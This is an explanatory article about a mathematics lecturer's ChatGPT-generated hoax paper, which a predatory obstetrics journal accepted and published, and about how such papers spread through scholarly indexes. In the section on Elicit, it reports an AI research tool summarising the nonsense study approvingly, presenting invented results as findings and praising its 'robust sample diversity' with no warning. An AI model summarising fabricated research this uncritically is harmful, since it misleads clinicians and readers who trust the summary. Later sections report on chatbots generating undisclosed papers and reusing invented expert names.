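# Pascual Diago's ChatGPT-written hoax paper and the journals that publish without review

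## Predatory journals and how they make money

In November 2025 the *Clinical Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology* published a nonsensical paper on how mathematics teaching affects childbirth. Pascual Diago, who teaches mathematics education at the University of Valencia, had generated the text with ChatGPT and submitted it to see whether anyone at the journal would stop it. He described the hoax two months after publication in *Forget pickles and ice cream*, a guest post on Retraction Watch, a site that covers retractions and research misconduct.

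A hoax paper is a deliberately worthless paper submitted to show that a journal does not check what it publishes. A journal's willingness to print one has a lot to do with who pays it and for what.

### What a journal does with a manuscript

An editor first screens submissions and rejects many manuscripts because they fall outside the journal's scope or are too weak to be worth a reviewer's time. The editor sends the rest out for peer review, in which independent experts assess a manuscript before the journal decides whether to publish it. The reviewers write comments, and the authors revise the paper or explain why they won't. The editor then accepts the paper, rejects it or sends the new version out for another round of review. In *Federal Trade Commission vs. OMICS Group Inc* (2019), the US District Court for the District of Nevada had to describe this process to judge a publisher that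 claimed to follow it. The court found that the process normally takes weeks or months and includes more than one round of substantive comments.

Under the older business model, libraries and individual readers pay for journals through subscriptions. An open-access journal is free to read and commonly covers its costs with an article processing charge (APC), which the author, or the author's university or funder, pays to have an accepted paper published. A rejected paper takes staff time and brings in no fee, so a publisher that relies on APCs makes more money by accepting more papers, and keeps more of each fee if it skips the review.

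Reputation normally holds this incentive in check. Authors pay for a place in a journal that their colleagues respect, and a journal known to print anything would lose them. Many sound journals charge authors to publish. *Predatory journals* (Laine, Babski and colleagues, 2025), an editorial by editors of leading medical journals, warns against predatory publishing, and one of its signatories came from *PLOS Medicine*, an open-access journal that charges authors. A predatory journal presents itself as scholarly and charges authors, but gives little or none of the review and editing it promises.

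### From the invitation to the invoice

The best evidence on how such a business runs comes from a lawsuit. In August 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, filed a complaint against OMICS Group, two related companies and their owner, Srinubabu Gedela. They ran hundreds of journals and scientific conferences from Hyderabad, India. Grant noted in *US Gov't Takes On Predatory Publishers* that the agency had never before pursued such a publisher. The FTC gathered company documents, customer complaints and sworn statements, so an outsider can use the case file to follow the business from the first email to the last demand for money.

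Predatory journals start by soliciting papers through mass email. The Journalist's Resource, a site that explains research to reporters, describes the typical invitation as repeated, excessively flattering, badly spelled and often far from the recipient's field. Diago's invitation came from an obstetrics journal and was signed by Henry Jackson, who praised his "significant impact" and wanted an answer within 24 hours. An extra email costs almost nothing to send, so the journals lose little when most go to the wrong people. In the survey *Faculty knowledge and attitudes regarding predatory open access journals*, 133 of 183 university and medical faculty members said a predatory journal had asked them for a paper, and 37 said they received unsolicited emails a few times a week.

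An author who follows up the email finds a website that looks respectable. OMICS advertised as many as 50,000 experts as editors and reviewers, but in the lawsuit it could produce only a list of 14,598 names and evidence that 380 of those people had agreed to serve. It also advertised high impact factors (an impact factor is the average number of citations that a journal's articles receive), which it had calculated from Google Scholar searches instead of taking them from the standard index. It told authors that its journals were in Medline and PubMed Central, two selective medical databases. They were in neither, and the US National Library of Medicine, which runs both, had asked OMICS to stop making the claim.

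Acceptance then comes quickly. Some authors were accepted within days, often with no reviewers' comments, and some of the listed editors swore that they had never received a manuscript to review. The FTC calculated from OMICS's documents that 49% of 69,000 published articles showed any trace of review. The figure is damning because OMICS promised to review every article, but it also means that "no review" would be an overstatement even for OMICS. Some of the other evidence came from hoaxes by two journalists, who sent OMICS journals deliberately flawed or unintelligible papers that the journals accepted.

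Predatory journals tend to disclose their fees late. Many OMICS invitations mentioned no fee and asked the recipient to submit by replying to the email, so authors could submit a manuscript without seeing a price. Some learned of the charge only after their papers were accepted. Diago's invoice, for $2,949, also came after acceptance. When authors objected and asked for their papers back, OMICS ignored them and kept demanding payment, and in some cases it removed the article only when the author threatened legal action. Because journals expect a manuscript that nobody else is publishing, an honest author who cannot withdraw a paper from one journal cannot take it to another, which gives the publisher leverage.

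In March 2019 the judge, Gloria Navarro, ruled for the FTC without a trial because the defendants had offered little beyond general denials. She found that they had deceived authors about peer review, impact factors, indexing and fees, and had advertised conference speakers and organisers who had never agreed to take part. She noted, however, that at least one author had found the fees clearly disclosed. Her order requires the companies to state all costs up front and bars them from calling a journal peer-reviewed unless outside experts actually assess the papers.

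Navarro also ordered the defendants to pay about $50.1 million. The FTC had calculated that sum by subtracting about $609,000 in refunds and chargebacks from the companies' gross revenue from August 2011 to July 2017. It therefore includes conference income and the fees of all authors, whether or not they were misled. The defendants objected to this, arguing that authors who returned with a second paper could hardly have been confused about the first. Navarro answered that the FTC did not have to prove that each customer had been misled, and that a returning author might still believe the claims about editors and indexing. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the judgment in *Federal Trade Commission v. OMICS Group Inc* (2020). One of the three judges dissented over the conference money, because the FTC's own sample had found false claims in only 60 of 100 conference advertisements,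 but agreed that fraud pervaded the journals.

OMICS stayed in business after the judgment. According to Physics Today's *Academic publisher fined $50 million for deceptive practices* (2019), the company was still publishing that April, while FTC staff looked for US bank accounts from which to collect. The offence was lying to paying customers, and the order still allows OMICS to publish work that no expert has read, provided it first tells the author that the work has not been reviewed.

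### Why authors pay

Some authors would not mind learning that their journal is predatory, but many say they did not know. *Wilfully submitting to and publishing in predatory journals* cites a study of 300 papers from journals deemed predatory, in which 70% of the corresponding authors said they were unaware of what kind of journal they had chosen. The true share is probably lower, because claiming ignorance is more comfortable than admitting knowledge. Still, a site with an editorial board and a working submission system could fool a careful person. *Unsolicited solicitations*, a study of the journals' invitation emails, reports that the victims include established scholars and people at prestigious institutions as well as beginners.

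In the faculty survey, 7 of the 169 people who answered the question said they had published in a predatory journal, and another 11 were unsure. When asked why, with more than one reason allowed, 10 ticked that they had not known, 6 that they could not get the article published elsewhere, and 6 that they wanted it accepted or published fast. These answers reflect both people who were deceived and willing customers who got something from the journal, but the numbers are far too small to give a ratio between the two.

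Researchers who pay these journals get a publication to list on their CVs. Universities hire and promote people partly on their publications, and where a committee counts papers without reading them, a paper from a journal that accepts everything counts as much as any other. *Journal indexation and predatory publishing*, a 2026 article written for family doctors in Malaysia, says that deadlines for finishing a postgraduate degree, qualifying for a grant or gaining a specialist credential also push people towards such journals, but notes that its sources do not establish how often any of these pressures is the cause. David Moher of the Ottawa Hospital said in a 2019 Stellenbosch University release that researchers may knowingly use such journals to advance their careers, and that stopping the flow of manuscripts would require academic institutions to change what they reward.

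Some authors pay predatory journals for fast publication and near-certain acceptance. Warning them about these journals will do little good, because they already know what they are buying. The arrangement cheats readers and the researchers who compete for the same posts with reviewed work. Laine and colleagues are most worried about readers, since a medical journal without review can put unvetted or fraudulent health information in front of the public.

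### Where the line falls

Jeffrey Beall, a librarian at the University of Colorado Denver, coined the term "predatory" for such publishers in 2010. The term is more apt when an author is deceived than when an author takes part willingly. For years, people used it without agreeing on what it covered. *What is a predatory journal?*, a 2018 literature review, attributed part of the problem to this lack of a definition, because funders and universities cannot easily write rules against something nobody has defined.

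In 2019 a group of researchers and publishers from ten countries settled on one, which Agnes Grudniewicz and colleagues published in *Nature*. The Journalist's Resource quotes it in full. Predatory journals and publishers are those that "prioritize self-interest at the expense of scholarship", and the group named four marks by which to know them:

- false or misleading information
- departures from best editorial and publication practice
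- a lack of transparency
- aggressive and indiscriminate solicitation

An "and/or" joins the four criteria, so a journal need not meet them all. *Checklists to detect potential predatory biomedical journals* reports that the group recognized this nuance, and that predatory journals differ in which criteria they meet and how fully they meet them.

The words "fee" and "peer review" do not appear in the definition. A lack of peer review would fall under the second criterion, departure from best practice, along with much smaller failings. This affects how to interpret a hoax like Diago's, which mainly tests whether anyone looks at the manuscript. A journal could fail that test through laziness while being open about its fees and staff, and another could review its papers properly but still send out masses of unwanted invitations.

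People disagree about which journals to call predatory. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of national science academies, argued in 2022 for a spectrum that runs from outright fraud to reputable publishers that set up second-tier journals to print rejected papers for a fee. Some scholars also call large established publishers predatory for charging authors high fees on top of library subscriptions, though that seems to stretch the word to mean "expensive". The case for caution is stronger with poor journals, because an honest journal with no money can have a clumsy website and look like a fraud, as the 2019 group itself pointed out. Others object that some good research appears in journals with bad reputations. Ivan Oransky, co-founder of Retraction Watch, told the Journalist's Resource that he doesn't love the term, but credits the discussion around it with teaching people that a claim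 of peer review may mean very little.

The 2019 definition did not settle what counts as a predatory journal. In *The Predation Index*, Hinze, Stockemer and Reidy (2025) found that researchers still lacked clear criteria, and proposed a ten-item index that scores how predatory a journal is. A score fits the facts better than a yes-or-no label, although a university deciding whether a paper counts towards promotion will need a cut-off.

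### Who keeps the lists, and what they count

Beall drew a line between predatory publishers and the rest by publishing a list of those he suspected, known as Beall's List. He relied largely on publishers' websites, which he compared with criteria on editors, business practices and ethics. Critics called the criteria subjective and opaque, objected to sorting publishers into just two groups, and accused him of treating open access itself as a sign of poor quality. The complaint about opacity is the weakest, since he published the criteria and let publishers appeal. He took the list down in 2017, though others have kept it up. Experimenters have since tested how well it identified journals that accept anything.

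That same year Cabells, a company in Beaumont, Texas, launched Predatory Reports, a subscription database of suspected predatory journals. Its staff check each suspect against more than 70 behaviours that they regard as signs of deception. According to Information Today Europe's *Cabells’ Predatory Reports Passes 15,000 Predatory Journals Listed*, each entry names the practices they found, so subscribers, but not others, can judge whether a listing is justified. A journal is listed if it meets "some of" the criteria, which leaves much to the staff's judgement.

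Cabells' database of predatory journals opened with 4,000 titles, according to UKSG's *Cabells’ Predatory Reports passes 15,000 predatory journals listed* (2021). The later figures come from a company announcement that Pakenham-Walsh (2026) shared with a health information forum in *Cabells’ Predatory Reports Database Hits 20,000 Deceptive Journals*.

| Date | Journals in Predatory Reports |
|---|---|
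| 2017 (launch) | 4,000 |
| 2019 | 10,000 |
| 2021 | 15,000 |
| 30 January 2026 | 20,274 |

Cabells' chief executive, Lacey Earle, took the latest figure as a sign that predatory publishers are becoming more active, helped by generative AI. Pakenham-Walsh also thought it showed that things were getting decidedly worse. The count is weak evidence for this, though they may be right. Cabells sells the database, which is more useful to customers when the problem is bigger. The company also says a recent upgrade to the database's technology let it add more journals in recent months, so some of the rise reflects faster listing.

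The dates also fit Earle's reading poorly. Cabells added about 5,000 journals between 2019 and 2021, then took more than four years to add the next 5,000. Both rates probably depend heavily on how quickly its staff could review suspected journals. If the rates reflected the growth of predatory publishing itself, that growth would have slowed just as ChatGPT arrived.

An older study, published in *BMC Medicine* in 2015, estimated that predatory journals published 53,000 articles in 2010 and 420,000 in 2014, across some 8,000 journals. Better record-keeping is unlikely to explain an eightfold rise in four years, but the estimate ends eight years before ChatGPT's release.

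## How the paper was written, accepted and published

Diago knew how a journal should handle a manuscript because he edits and reviews them himself. His University of Valencia staff page lists him as an associate editor of *SN Social Sciences*, a Springer Nature journal, and a referee for at least nine education research journals. He has 30 articles in indexed journals, so he did not need another. He earned a degree in mathematics in 2005 and a doctorate in physics and astrophysics in 2010. Since 2015 he has worked in the university's department of mathematics education, where he studies how young children solve problems and how teachers can use technology.

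In *Publishing has become dangerous*, Elhuyar's interview for a Basque science site, Diago explained why he changed fields. He loved astrophysics, but posts were scarce in 2008 and 2009, and he did not want to leave Spain for an opening at the Paris observatory. A private online university hired him to teach and gave him more and more courses on how to teach mathematics, which led him into that field.

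Diago has given several reasons for the hoax, and he admitted on Retraction Watch that he is still not entirely sure of them. He wanted revenge for the spam that academics receive every day. He also wanted to demonstrate what training courses tell researchers about predatory journals, though he doubted that anyone needed AI to learn it. Briefly's *The prime numbers of pregnant women* excerpts a report by the Spanish newspaper El País, which reached him by phone. He told the newspaper that his intention was somewhere between a joke and a denunciation, and it reported that he had been getting ten invitations a day.

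Diago told Elhuyar that he had struggled to get his permanent post because of what he called unwritten criteria concerning the date of one of his articles. He got the post in 2025 but still resented how it had gone. He said the pressure to publish pushes researchers into unethical behaviour and is unfair to those who lose working time to motherhood or to duties outside research.

Diago was therefore not a neutral tester. But he objected to spam and to the way universities count papers, and he seems to have had nothing against this journal until it wrote to him. He chose it because he found it embarrassing that an obstetrics journal had invited him without checking who he was.

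### The invitation

Retraction Watch published several of the journal's messages alongside Diago's account, so parts of the story do not depend on his memory. The earliest is Jackson's invitation of 11 August 2025, which opens "Hi Dear Doctor". Jackson assured Diago that his latest research would be "a perfect fit", but did not mention mathematics, education or any paper Diago had written. A note in brackets after the journal's name at the bottom reads "The related journal can be chosen", so Jackson was apparently collecting papers for more than one journal and did not much mind which one Diago picked.

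Other details suggest a bulk mailing. Jackson set a deadline of 7 November but said authors could "demand" more time. He would accept research papers, reviews, case reports, opinions or images. He presented this email as a follow-up to one sent earlier in August, and blamed Diago's busy schedule for the lack of a reply.

A reminder with the same signature came from an address at a different domain on 27 October. Jackson offered to find out "what the problem is and try to fix it", and asked Diago to respond if he wanted the follow-ups to stop. This reminder probably prompted the hoax, since Diago replied in October and had an answer by the 29th. He says the journal's website listed no Henry Jackson among its staff.

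### What Diago sent

He replied with an absurd title and abstract, and says that ChatGPT generated the entire manuscript. The title was *Obstetric Paradoxes and Didactic Equations*, with a subtitle about how teaching mathematics affects childbirth "and Beyond". The abstract introduces a new field called "Gyneco-Obstetric Algebraic Didactics", or GOAD, which uses obstetric metaphors to teach mathematics to women in late pregnancy and first-year mathematics students. The field is based on an "Ovary-Function Theorem", which the abstract names but does not state.

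The hoax paper also includes a "Cervix-Dilation Equation". *Pregnancy Cravings for Prime Numbers?*, The Scientist's reprint of Diago's account, gives the formula as D = √πr². If the root covers the whole expression, D is the square root of a circle's area, or about 1.77 times the radius. Midwives and obstetricians measure dilation as a diameter, which is twice the radius. The equation would therefore understate dilation by about 11%, and it doesn't explain the difference.

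The main finding is that explaining non-Euclidean (curved) spaces through "pelvic retroversion", a backward tilt of the pelvis, improves calculus scores and lowers birth anxiety by 13.7%. In a case study of pregnant mathematicians and aspiring gynaecologists, adding the Fibonacci sequence to charts that track labour caused "mild cravings for prime numbers". The abstract ends by calling for research on "cesarean matrices".

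ChatGPT's abstract had the usual parts. It introduced a concept, described an intervention, reported an effect to one decimal place and recommended further work, so someone checking only for those parts would have found nothing missing. But the sentences make no sense, and a reader can see that without training in medicine or mathematics.

On 29 October someone signing as Amelia Sandra, who according to Diago was also missing from the journal's staff list, asked for the full article so that she could forward it to the "quality department". Diago went back to ChatGPT to produce it, which El País reported took him a few minutes. The newspaper described the result as six pages on supposed experiments that used mathematical metaphors to relieve anxiety in 60 pregnant women and their fetuses. Diago says he deliberately included graphs that explained nothing, along with results and conclusions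 that nobody could believe.

Diago signed the paper "Pascual Chiago" because he wanted no credit for it and did not want it among his genuine publications. He kept the false name close to his own because he had to send the manuscript from his university email account. He also invented a post for Chiago in a department of "Didactics of Mathematics and Obstetrics".

The reference list included works that do not exist. Diago invented some of the journals and gave the cited authors names such as Sneakydez, Trickón, Sneakarez, Hoodvez and Cheatillo. Most of these names add a Spanish ending to an English word for dishonesty, and he hoped that somebody would get the joke.

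He submitted the article on 3 November. Minutes later Sandra told him it had gone to the journal's "professional review team", and he assumed the experiment would end there.

### The review

Nine days later, on 12 November 2025, Susan Lee, who signed as a peer review assistant, emailed Diago a "final reminder" about his revised manuscript (Lee, 2025, *Alert*). She told him that his silence was "a serious concern" and threatened to escalate the matter to an unnamed "department" unless he sent a written explanation within 24 hours. Diago says that he had received no review comments before then, and that six identical emails containing them arrived.

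The Clinical Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology's *Article Peer-Review Report* (2025) gave Diago until 13 November to return a revised version. He still had a day left when Lee accused him of ignoring the journal.

In her email she also demanded payment, telling Diago it was his "professional obligation" to complete the process by "clearing the due invoice without further delay". By Diago's account, no invoice existed yet, because the journal sent it only after final acceptance. An earlier invoice may have gone astray, as the earlier reminders supposedly had, or Diago may have misremembered the order of events. Most likely, Lee sent a stock message written for authors who had stopped answering, whatever stage their papers had reached. In any of these cases, someone at the journal was treating payment as owed before the editor had given final acceptance.

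The review report consists of marks, five suggestions and a verdict. The journal rated eight qualities, each worth 8 points for "Excellent", 7 for "Good", 4 for "Fair" or 0 for "Poor". Chiago's paper got "Good" for originality, ethics, references and language (the last misspelt as "Goods"), and "Fair" for clarity, data analysis, accuracy and writing. These marks add up to 44 points out of 64.

The reviewer called the manuscript "fairly written and interesting" and thanked the author for his hard work. The reviewer first asked for more detail on how he had chosen participants, designed the study and analysed the results in "both experiments (mathematics practice and gynecology learning)". The second request was for a clearer explanation of the reasons for combining mathematical equations with obstetric paradoxes.

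These two comments suggest that somebody did open the file. A person could have written the second from the title alone, but the reference to two experiments probably came from the text. The letter is consistent with somebody skimming the paper, or giving it to a chatbot and pasting in the answer. The comments did not affect the verdict, however. A reviewer who cannot tell how a clinical study chose its patients has no grounds for accepting it, but the journal classed this problem under "minor modifications".

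The other three suggestions have nothing to do with the paper. Chiago is asked to discuss molecular modelling, the effects of pH, temperature and ionic strength, and nanocurcumin (tiny particles of curcumin, a compound in turmeric), citing four articles. These appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Liquids*, *Luminescence*, *Spectrochimica Acta Part A* and the *Journal of Molecular Structure*, all of which cover chemistry or spectroscopy.

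Reviewers sometimes demand citations to raise someone's citation count, and this list looks like an example. A reader who commented under Diago's account noticed that all four articles share an author, at Islamic Azad University in Iran. The same reader rightly warned that it would be premature to conclude that this author was involved. The list doesn't show who drew it up or why. Another reader looked through the references of several recent articles in the journal and found only plausible works on obstetrics and gynaecology. The practice may therefore not be routine there, though a few articles are too small a sample to be sure.

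The editor asked Diago to highlight all his modifications. Diago, by now irritated, made no changes to the text, highlighted passages at random in yellow and returned the paper five minutes later.

Diago added the four citations without looking up the articles. He invented titles and authors for them, including "Me-Lo, I." and "Nvent, O.", which together sound like *me lo invento*, Spanish for "I'm making it up". El País counted four references under that name in the published paper, the same number the reviewer had requested. Diago had probably kept the journal details from the letter, which would also explain why a scholarly index later linked the paper to two of the real articles.

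Less than an hour after he sent this version, he had the editor's final acceptance.

### The checks that would have stopped it

An editor screening the paper for scope would have had to decide whether a study of calculus scores belonged in an obstetrics journal. The title and abstract are full of obstetric terms, so a keyword filter would have let the paper through, and so might a hurried person who read only the title. The reviewer's question about combining the two disciplines was about scope, but the journal accepted the paper without an answer.

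The journal could easily have checked the author's identity. Lee sent her email to Pascual Diago's university account but began it "Dear Pascual Chiago". A search of the university's staff pages would have turned up Diago, but no department of mathematics and obstetrics. This is the most forgivable of the failures, because the address was genuine and a surname can differ from the one in an email account for innocent reasons. A busy editor at a good journal might have let it pass too.

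The Clinical Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology had no excuse for rating the paper's ethics "Good". Researchers who experiment on pregnant women need the women's consent and approval from an ethics committee, and medical journals normally require authors to name the committee. No experiment took place, so no committee can have approved it, yet none of the journal's five suggestions was about approval or consent. If ChatGPT had made up an approval statement, one email to the university would have exposed it. The check is meant to protect patients, and a journal that skips it would also publish a real study that had harmed someone.

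The evidence on the figures is weaker because it comes mainly from Diago's description of them. He says a cursory glance at the paper would have been enough to see that it made no sense. The reviewer did not comment on any graph and rated the data analysis "Fair".

The references could have exposed the hoax at either submission. The first list already included Cheatillo and his colleagues, as well as journals that nobody could have found, but the reviewer rated it "Good". An editor can check a reference in a few seconds, without knowing the subject, by pasting its title into a search engine. The check was even easier at the second submission because the journal had supplied the four new references. Anyone who compared the revised list with the review letter would have wondered why all four were credited to Me-Lo and Nvent.

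The editor could also have compared the two versions of the manuscript, which most word processors can do automatically. The reviewer had asked for new material on methods, theory, molecular modelling, pH and nanocurcumin, and the resubmitted text contained none of it. Nobody seems to have checked, although there was time to do so in the hour between resubmission and acceptance.

None of these checks requires training in obstetrics. Diago had made the fake about as easy to detect as possible, so the journal's failure to catch it is strong evidence about how it handled this paper. It doesn't show how the journal would handle a competent fake with real references and believable numbers, though there is little reason to expect better.

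### Publication without payment

The invoice for the article processing charge came shortly after acceptance. Diago had two to three days to pay, but did not intend to. On 18 November he received a reminder from a "Robbie Williams", who shares a name with the British pop singer. Diago replied in mock anger, with references to the singer's songs, and attached an AI-generated receipt from the "CheatBank of Spain". He later conceded that the receipt was perhaps excessive, but considered it poetic justice.

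Diago had assumed that the journal would not publish until he paid, so he had not expected his test to put a false medical study into circulation. A few days later he told a colleague the story and discovered that the paper was on the journal's website. It had a DOI, a permanent identifier registered for a publication, but a DOI does not show that anybody reviewed the paper.

The fake receipt may not have been what got the paper published. Requests for payment continued after Diago sent it, so whoever kept the accounts did not accept it as payment. Diago also gives the date on which he sent the receipt but not the date on which the paper went online, so the journal may have published the paper before he replied. *Exercício de narcisismo acadêmico* (2026), from the research-integrity pages of the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, comes close to implying that the receipt worked, saying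 that nobody noticed the joke and that the article appeared some days later.

The journal more probably publishes first and collects its fee afterwards. Putting a file on a website costs very little, and it gives the journal the same leverage that OMICS had over authors who wanted to withdraw their papers. That leverage works only on people who want their paper to be taken seriously, and Diago did not.

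The journal took no more care with production than with review. A reader found the hoax paper's title on another article in the same issue, both in the suggested citation and at the top of every page of the PDF. Anyone who copied that citation would have credited *Obstetric Paradoxes and Didactic Equations* to that article's authors, who had nothing to do with Diago.

Other people have confirmed that the paper appeared. *I Published a Fake Paper on Pregnancy Cravings for Prime Numbers*, a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, linked to it on the journal's website and to an archived copy in case the journal took it down. The invitation, Lee's threat and the review report are also available to read. Together these documents show that the journal solicited a paper from a man outside its field, accepted nonsense subject to minor changes, demanded money and published the result.

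Only Diago's word supports the rest of the story. He says that he changed only the references before resubmitting, that the paper was accepted in less than an hour, that the invoice was for $2,949 and that he never paid it. The claim that ChatGPT wrote the text also rests on his word, but that matters little for judging the journal, which should have rejected the paper whoever wrote it. The timing matters more, because without it one could imagine that somebody had looked at the second version. His account is believable, and he gave it under his own name, with dates that the journal could check against its records. But he was angry, set out to embarrass the journal and enjoys telling a good story, so a small error in the sequence, such as the date of the first invoice, would not be surprising.

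Pesquisa FAPESP identifies the publisher as Heighten Science Publications, an open-access company, and a reader on Retraction Watch recalled that it was on Beall's List nine or ten years ago. Pesquisa FAPESP, Retraction Watch and Elhuyar include no comment from Heighten or the journal, and none of them mentions a retraction.

Diago stopped answering the journal after 18 November, but by his account Robbie Williams kept emailing him every five or six days to ask for payment. In an update posted under his article on 18 March 2026, Diago reported that the demands were still arriving. Two days earlier he had received an email about "ethical guidelines", which told him that he "should publish it anywhere without withdrawal" of his manuscript from the journal. The sender presumably meant "should not publish".

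## Where the paper went after publication

Researchers mostly find papers through databases, search engines and AI search tools, so few people would have come across Diago's paper by browsing the journal's website. Most of these services add papers automatically, so the journal's editor may be the last person to judge a paper before it reaches a reader.

### How a paper gets into the databases

The first step is registering a DOI. The publisher joins a registration agency, usually Crossref for journals. It then writes a record of each paper, with the title, authors, journal, date, web address and often the list of references, and sends it to the agency. The agency requires certain details in a set format, but nobody there reads the paper or asks to see the reviews.

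OpenAlex, a free and open catalogue of scholarly work, collects these records in bulk from Crossref and other sources, and its software links each paper to its authors, its journal and the works it cites. Google Scholar instead crawls the web for scholarly papers. In *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, Haider, Söderström and colleagues (2024) describe the search engine's entry criteria as mainly technical. Anyone can upload a paper for it to index, with or without a university post, and users cannot limit a search to peer-reviewed work.

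AI literature tools come last. They search an index for papers relevant to a user's question, then use a language model to summarise them. If the index contains a bad paper, the tools can retrieve it like any other.

Selective databases such as Scopus and Web of Science are the main exception, because they assess a journal before including it. But they assess the journal as a whole and do not review each article again. The route from the *Clinical Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology* to an AI summary bypasses these databases, and nobody along it is responsible for deciding whether a paper makes sense.

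### What OpenAlex recorded

A reader commented under Diago's account of the hoax on Retraction Watch that OpenAlex already listed the paper, and gave the record's address. That comment is the only source for the description of the record below.

OpenAlex had labelled the paper "diamond" open access, which means that neither readers nor authors pay. As the reader pointed out, Diago had indeed paid nothing, but only because he ignored the bill. The journal charges authors, so the label misrepresented its policy, probably because OpenAlex had no fee on file for it.

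The reader also found that OpenAlex had linked the paper to two of the works it cited. In its review letter, the journal had told Diago to cite both articles, which were real but irrelevant. Diago cited them with false titles and authors, so the software presumably matched them by journal, volume and page. Another reader noticed that the letter gave the volume number of one requested article as 1296 instead of 1269. An error like that may explain why OpenAlex linked only two of the four requested articles.

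Each of the two articles gained a citation from an author who had never looked at it. A single citation matters little, but universities and funders use citation counts to assess researchers, and those counts include citations that reviewers demand as well as ones that authors choose.

The reader did not mention any links to the works of Cheatillo and his colleagues, and there were almost certainly none, because software cannot link a reference to a work that does not exist. A missing link is only weak evidence of a fake, since software also fails to match some references in genuine papers, such as those with misspelt titles or those to obscure books. The invented references were among the clearest signs that the paper was a fake, but the index left them out and kept two that looked normal.

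The journal misprinted the citation on another article, pairing Diago's title with that article's DOI. Software that matches references by DOI will credit that article's authors, while software that matches by title may credit Chiago.

According to one reader, people have also commented on the hoax on PubPeer, a site where anyone can discuss published papers without the publisher's permission. Comments there can warn readers who check the site, but they do not remove a paper from an index. Another reader, who had published hoax papers under the names of pets, said that somebody had exposed the papers on PubPeer and the publishers had done nothing. One of those papers has since been cited.

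### A favourable summary from Elicit

WHSLA's *Entertaining Read* (2026), a post on a Wisconsin health librarians' blog, reports that the paper is listed in both OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The post credits a commenter, but the reader who gave the OpenAlex address did not mention Google Scholar, so the evidence for the Google Scholar listing is the blog post.

The blog also reproduces a summary of the paper by Elicit, an AI tool that finds and summarises research. The summary describes the work as "an innovative approach" with "significant cognitive and emotional benefits" for pregnant mathematicians and gynaecology students. It lists 60 participants in each group and credits the study with "robust sample diversity", although the sample is very narrow, consisting entirely of pregnant mathematicians and gynaecology students.

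Elicit seems to have had access to the full text, because it gave the number of participants, which Diago's abstract does not. It also seems to have extracted the details correctly, since El País reported the same 60 pregnant women and the journal's reviewer referred to two experiments. But Elicit presented these details as findings and added praise that would make a reader less likely to open the paper and see the joke.

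The blog's version of Elicit's summary contains misspellings such as "Overay-Function Theorem", which a language model would be unlikely to produce, so the librarian may have retyped it. The post also doesn't give the question that produced the summary. The post is good evidence that Elicit would summarise the paper approvingly, but it doesn't show that Elicit would return the paper to a midwife who asked about anxiety in labour.

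WHSLA was not surprised by the summary, because Elicit uses OpenAlex as one of its sources. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, checked 100 references and found that dedicated research tools such as Elicit almost never invent them. These tools retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation, which guards against nonexistent papers but not against a published hoax like Diago's. They can also inherit small errors from the index, which may be why Elicit cited "Chiago Pascual et al.", with the names reversed and co-authors whom Diago never mentioned.

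Simon Linacre of Cabells told Civinini, in *The Zombie Scientific Archive*, that AI cannot identify predatory journals. He added that people who rely on AI summaries do not read the papers, so they are unlikely to notice either. Linacre has an interest in saying this, since his company sells the kind of list that an AI tool could check. But the summary that WHSLA reproduced contains no warning about the journal.

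### Archives and new invitations

Like most periodicals, the journal has an ISSN, an eight-digit number that cataloguers use to identify a publication and that has little to do with its quality. According to ISSN Portal's *ISSN Record 2640-2890*, the cataloguers based their description on the journal's first issue, from 2017, and the latest issue they consulted was from 2018.

The record also lists two services that keep copies of journals in case the publisher's website disappears, Portico and a network run by the Public Knowledge Project. Both listed the journal as preserved as of 12 February 2026. But the portal describes it as "partly archived" and the record does not list individual articles, so it is unclear whether Chiago's was saved. If it was, it could outlast the journal. Linacre told Civinini that many preprint servers, which host papers before peer review, do not take part in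 such schemes. A nonsense paper in a predatory journal may therefore be more likely to survive than a sound preprint.

Publication also brought Diago more of the spam that had provoked the hoax. In the week he published his account, the manager of a gynaecology conference told him by email that his paper "was identified as pertinent to themes under consideration". On 16 March 2026 the *International Journal of Clinical Obstetrics and Gynaecology* and the *Obstetrics & Gynecology International Journal* both asked Dr Pascual Chiago for articles to complete their issues. Diago, who is the only source for these emails, predicted that they would mark the end of Chiago's career, at least for now.

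The false name makes the two journal invitations easier to trace than ordinary spam, whose recipients can rarely tell where the sender found them. Chiago had published only one paper, so the senders most likely took his name and address from it or got them from the journal that published it. The press had also reported the name by March, but anyone who had read those reports would have known not to write to him. The invitations suggest that publishing in one such journal puts an author on the mailing lists of others, but they do not show how the two inviting journals treat the manuscripts they receive.

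### Invented papers and invented authors

Google Scholar was listing papers written by ChatGPT well before Diago's hoax. Haider and colleagues searched it for two stock phrases that the chatbot used at the time, one about the date of its "last knowledge update" and the other about being unable to look up current information. They found 227 papers, read them together, and excluded those whose authors had used the chatbot openly or for a legitimate purpose, which left 139 with undeclared or deceptive use.

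| Where the 139 papers appeared | Papers |
|---|---|
| Journals outside the selective databases | 89 |
| Journals covered by such databases or registers | 19 |
| Student papers in university databases | 19 |
| Working papers, mostly preprints | 12 |

The researchers then searched the web for the titles of the papers on health and the environment. They found the 20 health papers at 46 web addresses and the 27 environmental papers at 56, about two per paper. A journal that retracts a paper does not control copies on other sites.

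The search could find only papers that still contained an obvious trace of the chatbot, so it cannot measure what share of Google Scholar is fabricated. Diago's abstract contains neither phrase, so the search would have missed his paper unless the full text contained one.

In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) looked for invented authors. Language models tend to reuse a few names when they make up an expert. The researchers gave each model 30 prompts asking for a fictional expert. One version of Anthropic's Claude from May 2025 answered with "Elena Vasquez" about two-thirds of the time, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave "Aris Thorne" in 93% of its answers. Brzozowski and Chung then searched for scholarly work published under these names.

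Brzozowski and Chung made their largest find on Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. Anyone with a free account can create a DOI there, as Maiberg (2026) points out in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*. They searched Zenodo for two journal titles that had come up alongside the invented names and found 1,655 records. Both journals have websites, but neither has an entry in Crossref. The records gave publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but the DOI agency's timestamps, which an uploader cannot alter, show that 99% of them were registered in March and April 2026, including 991 in March.

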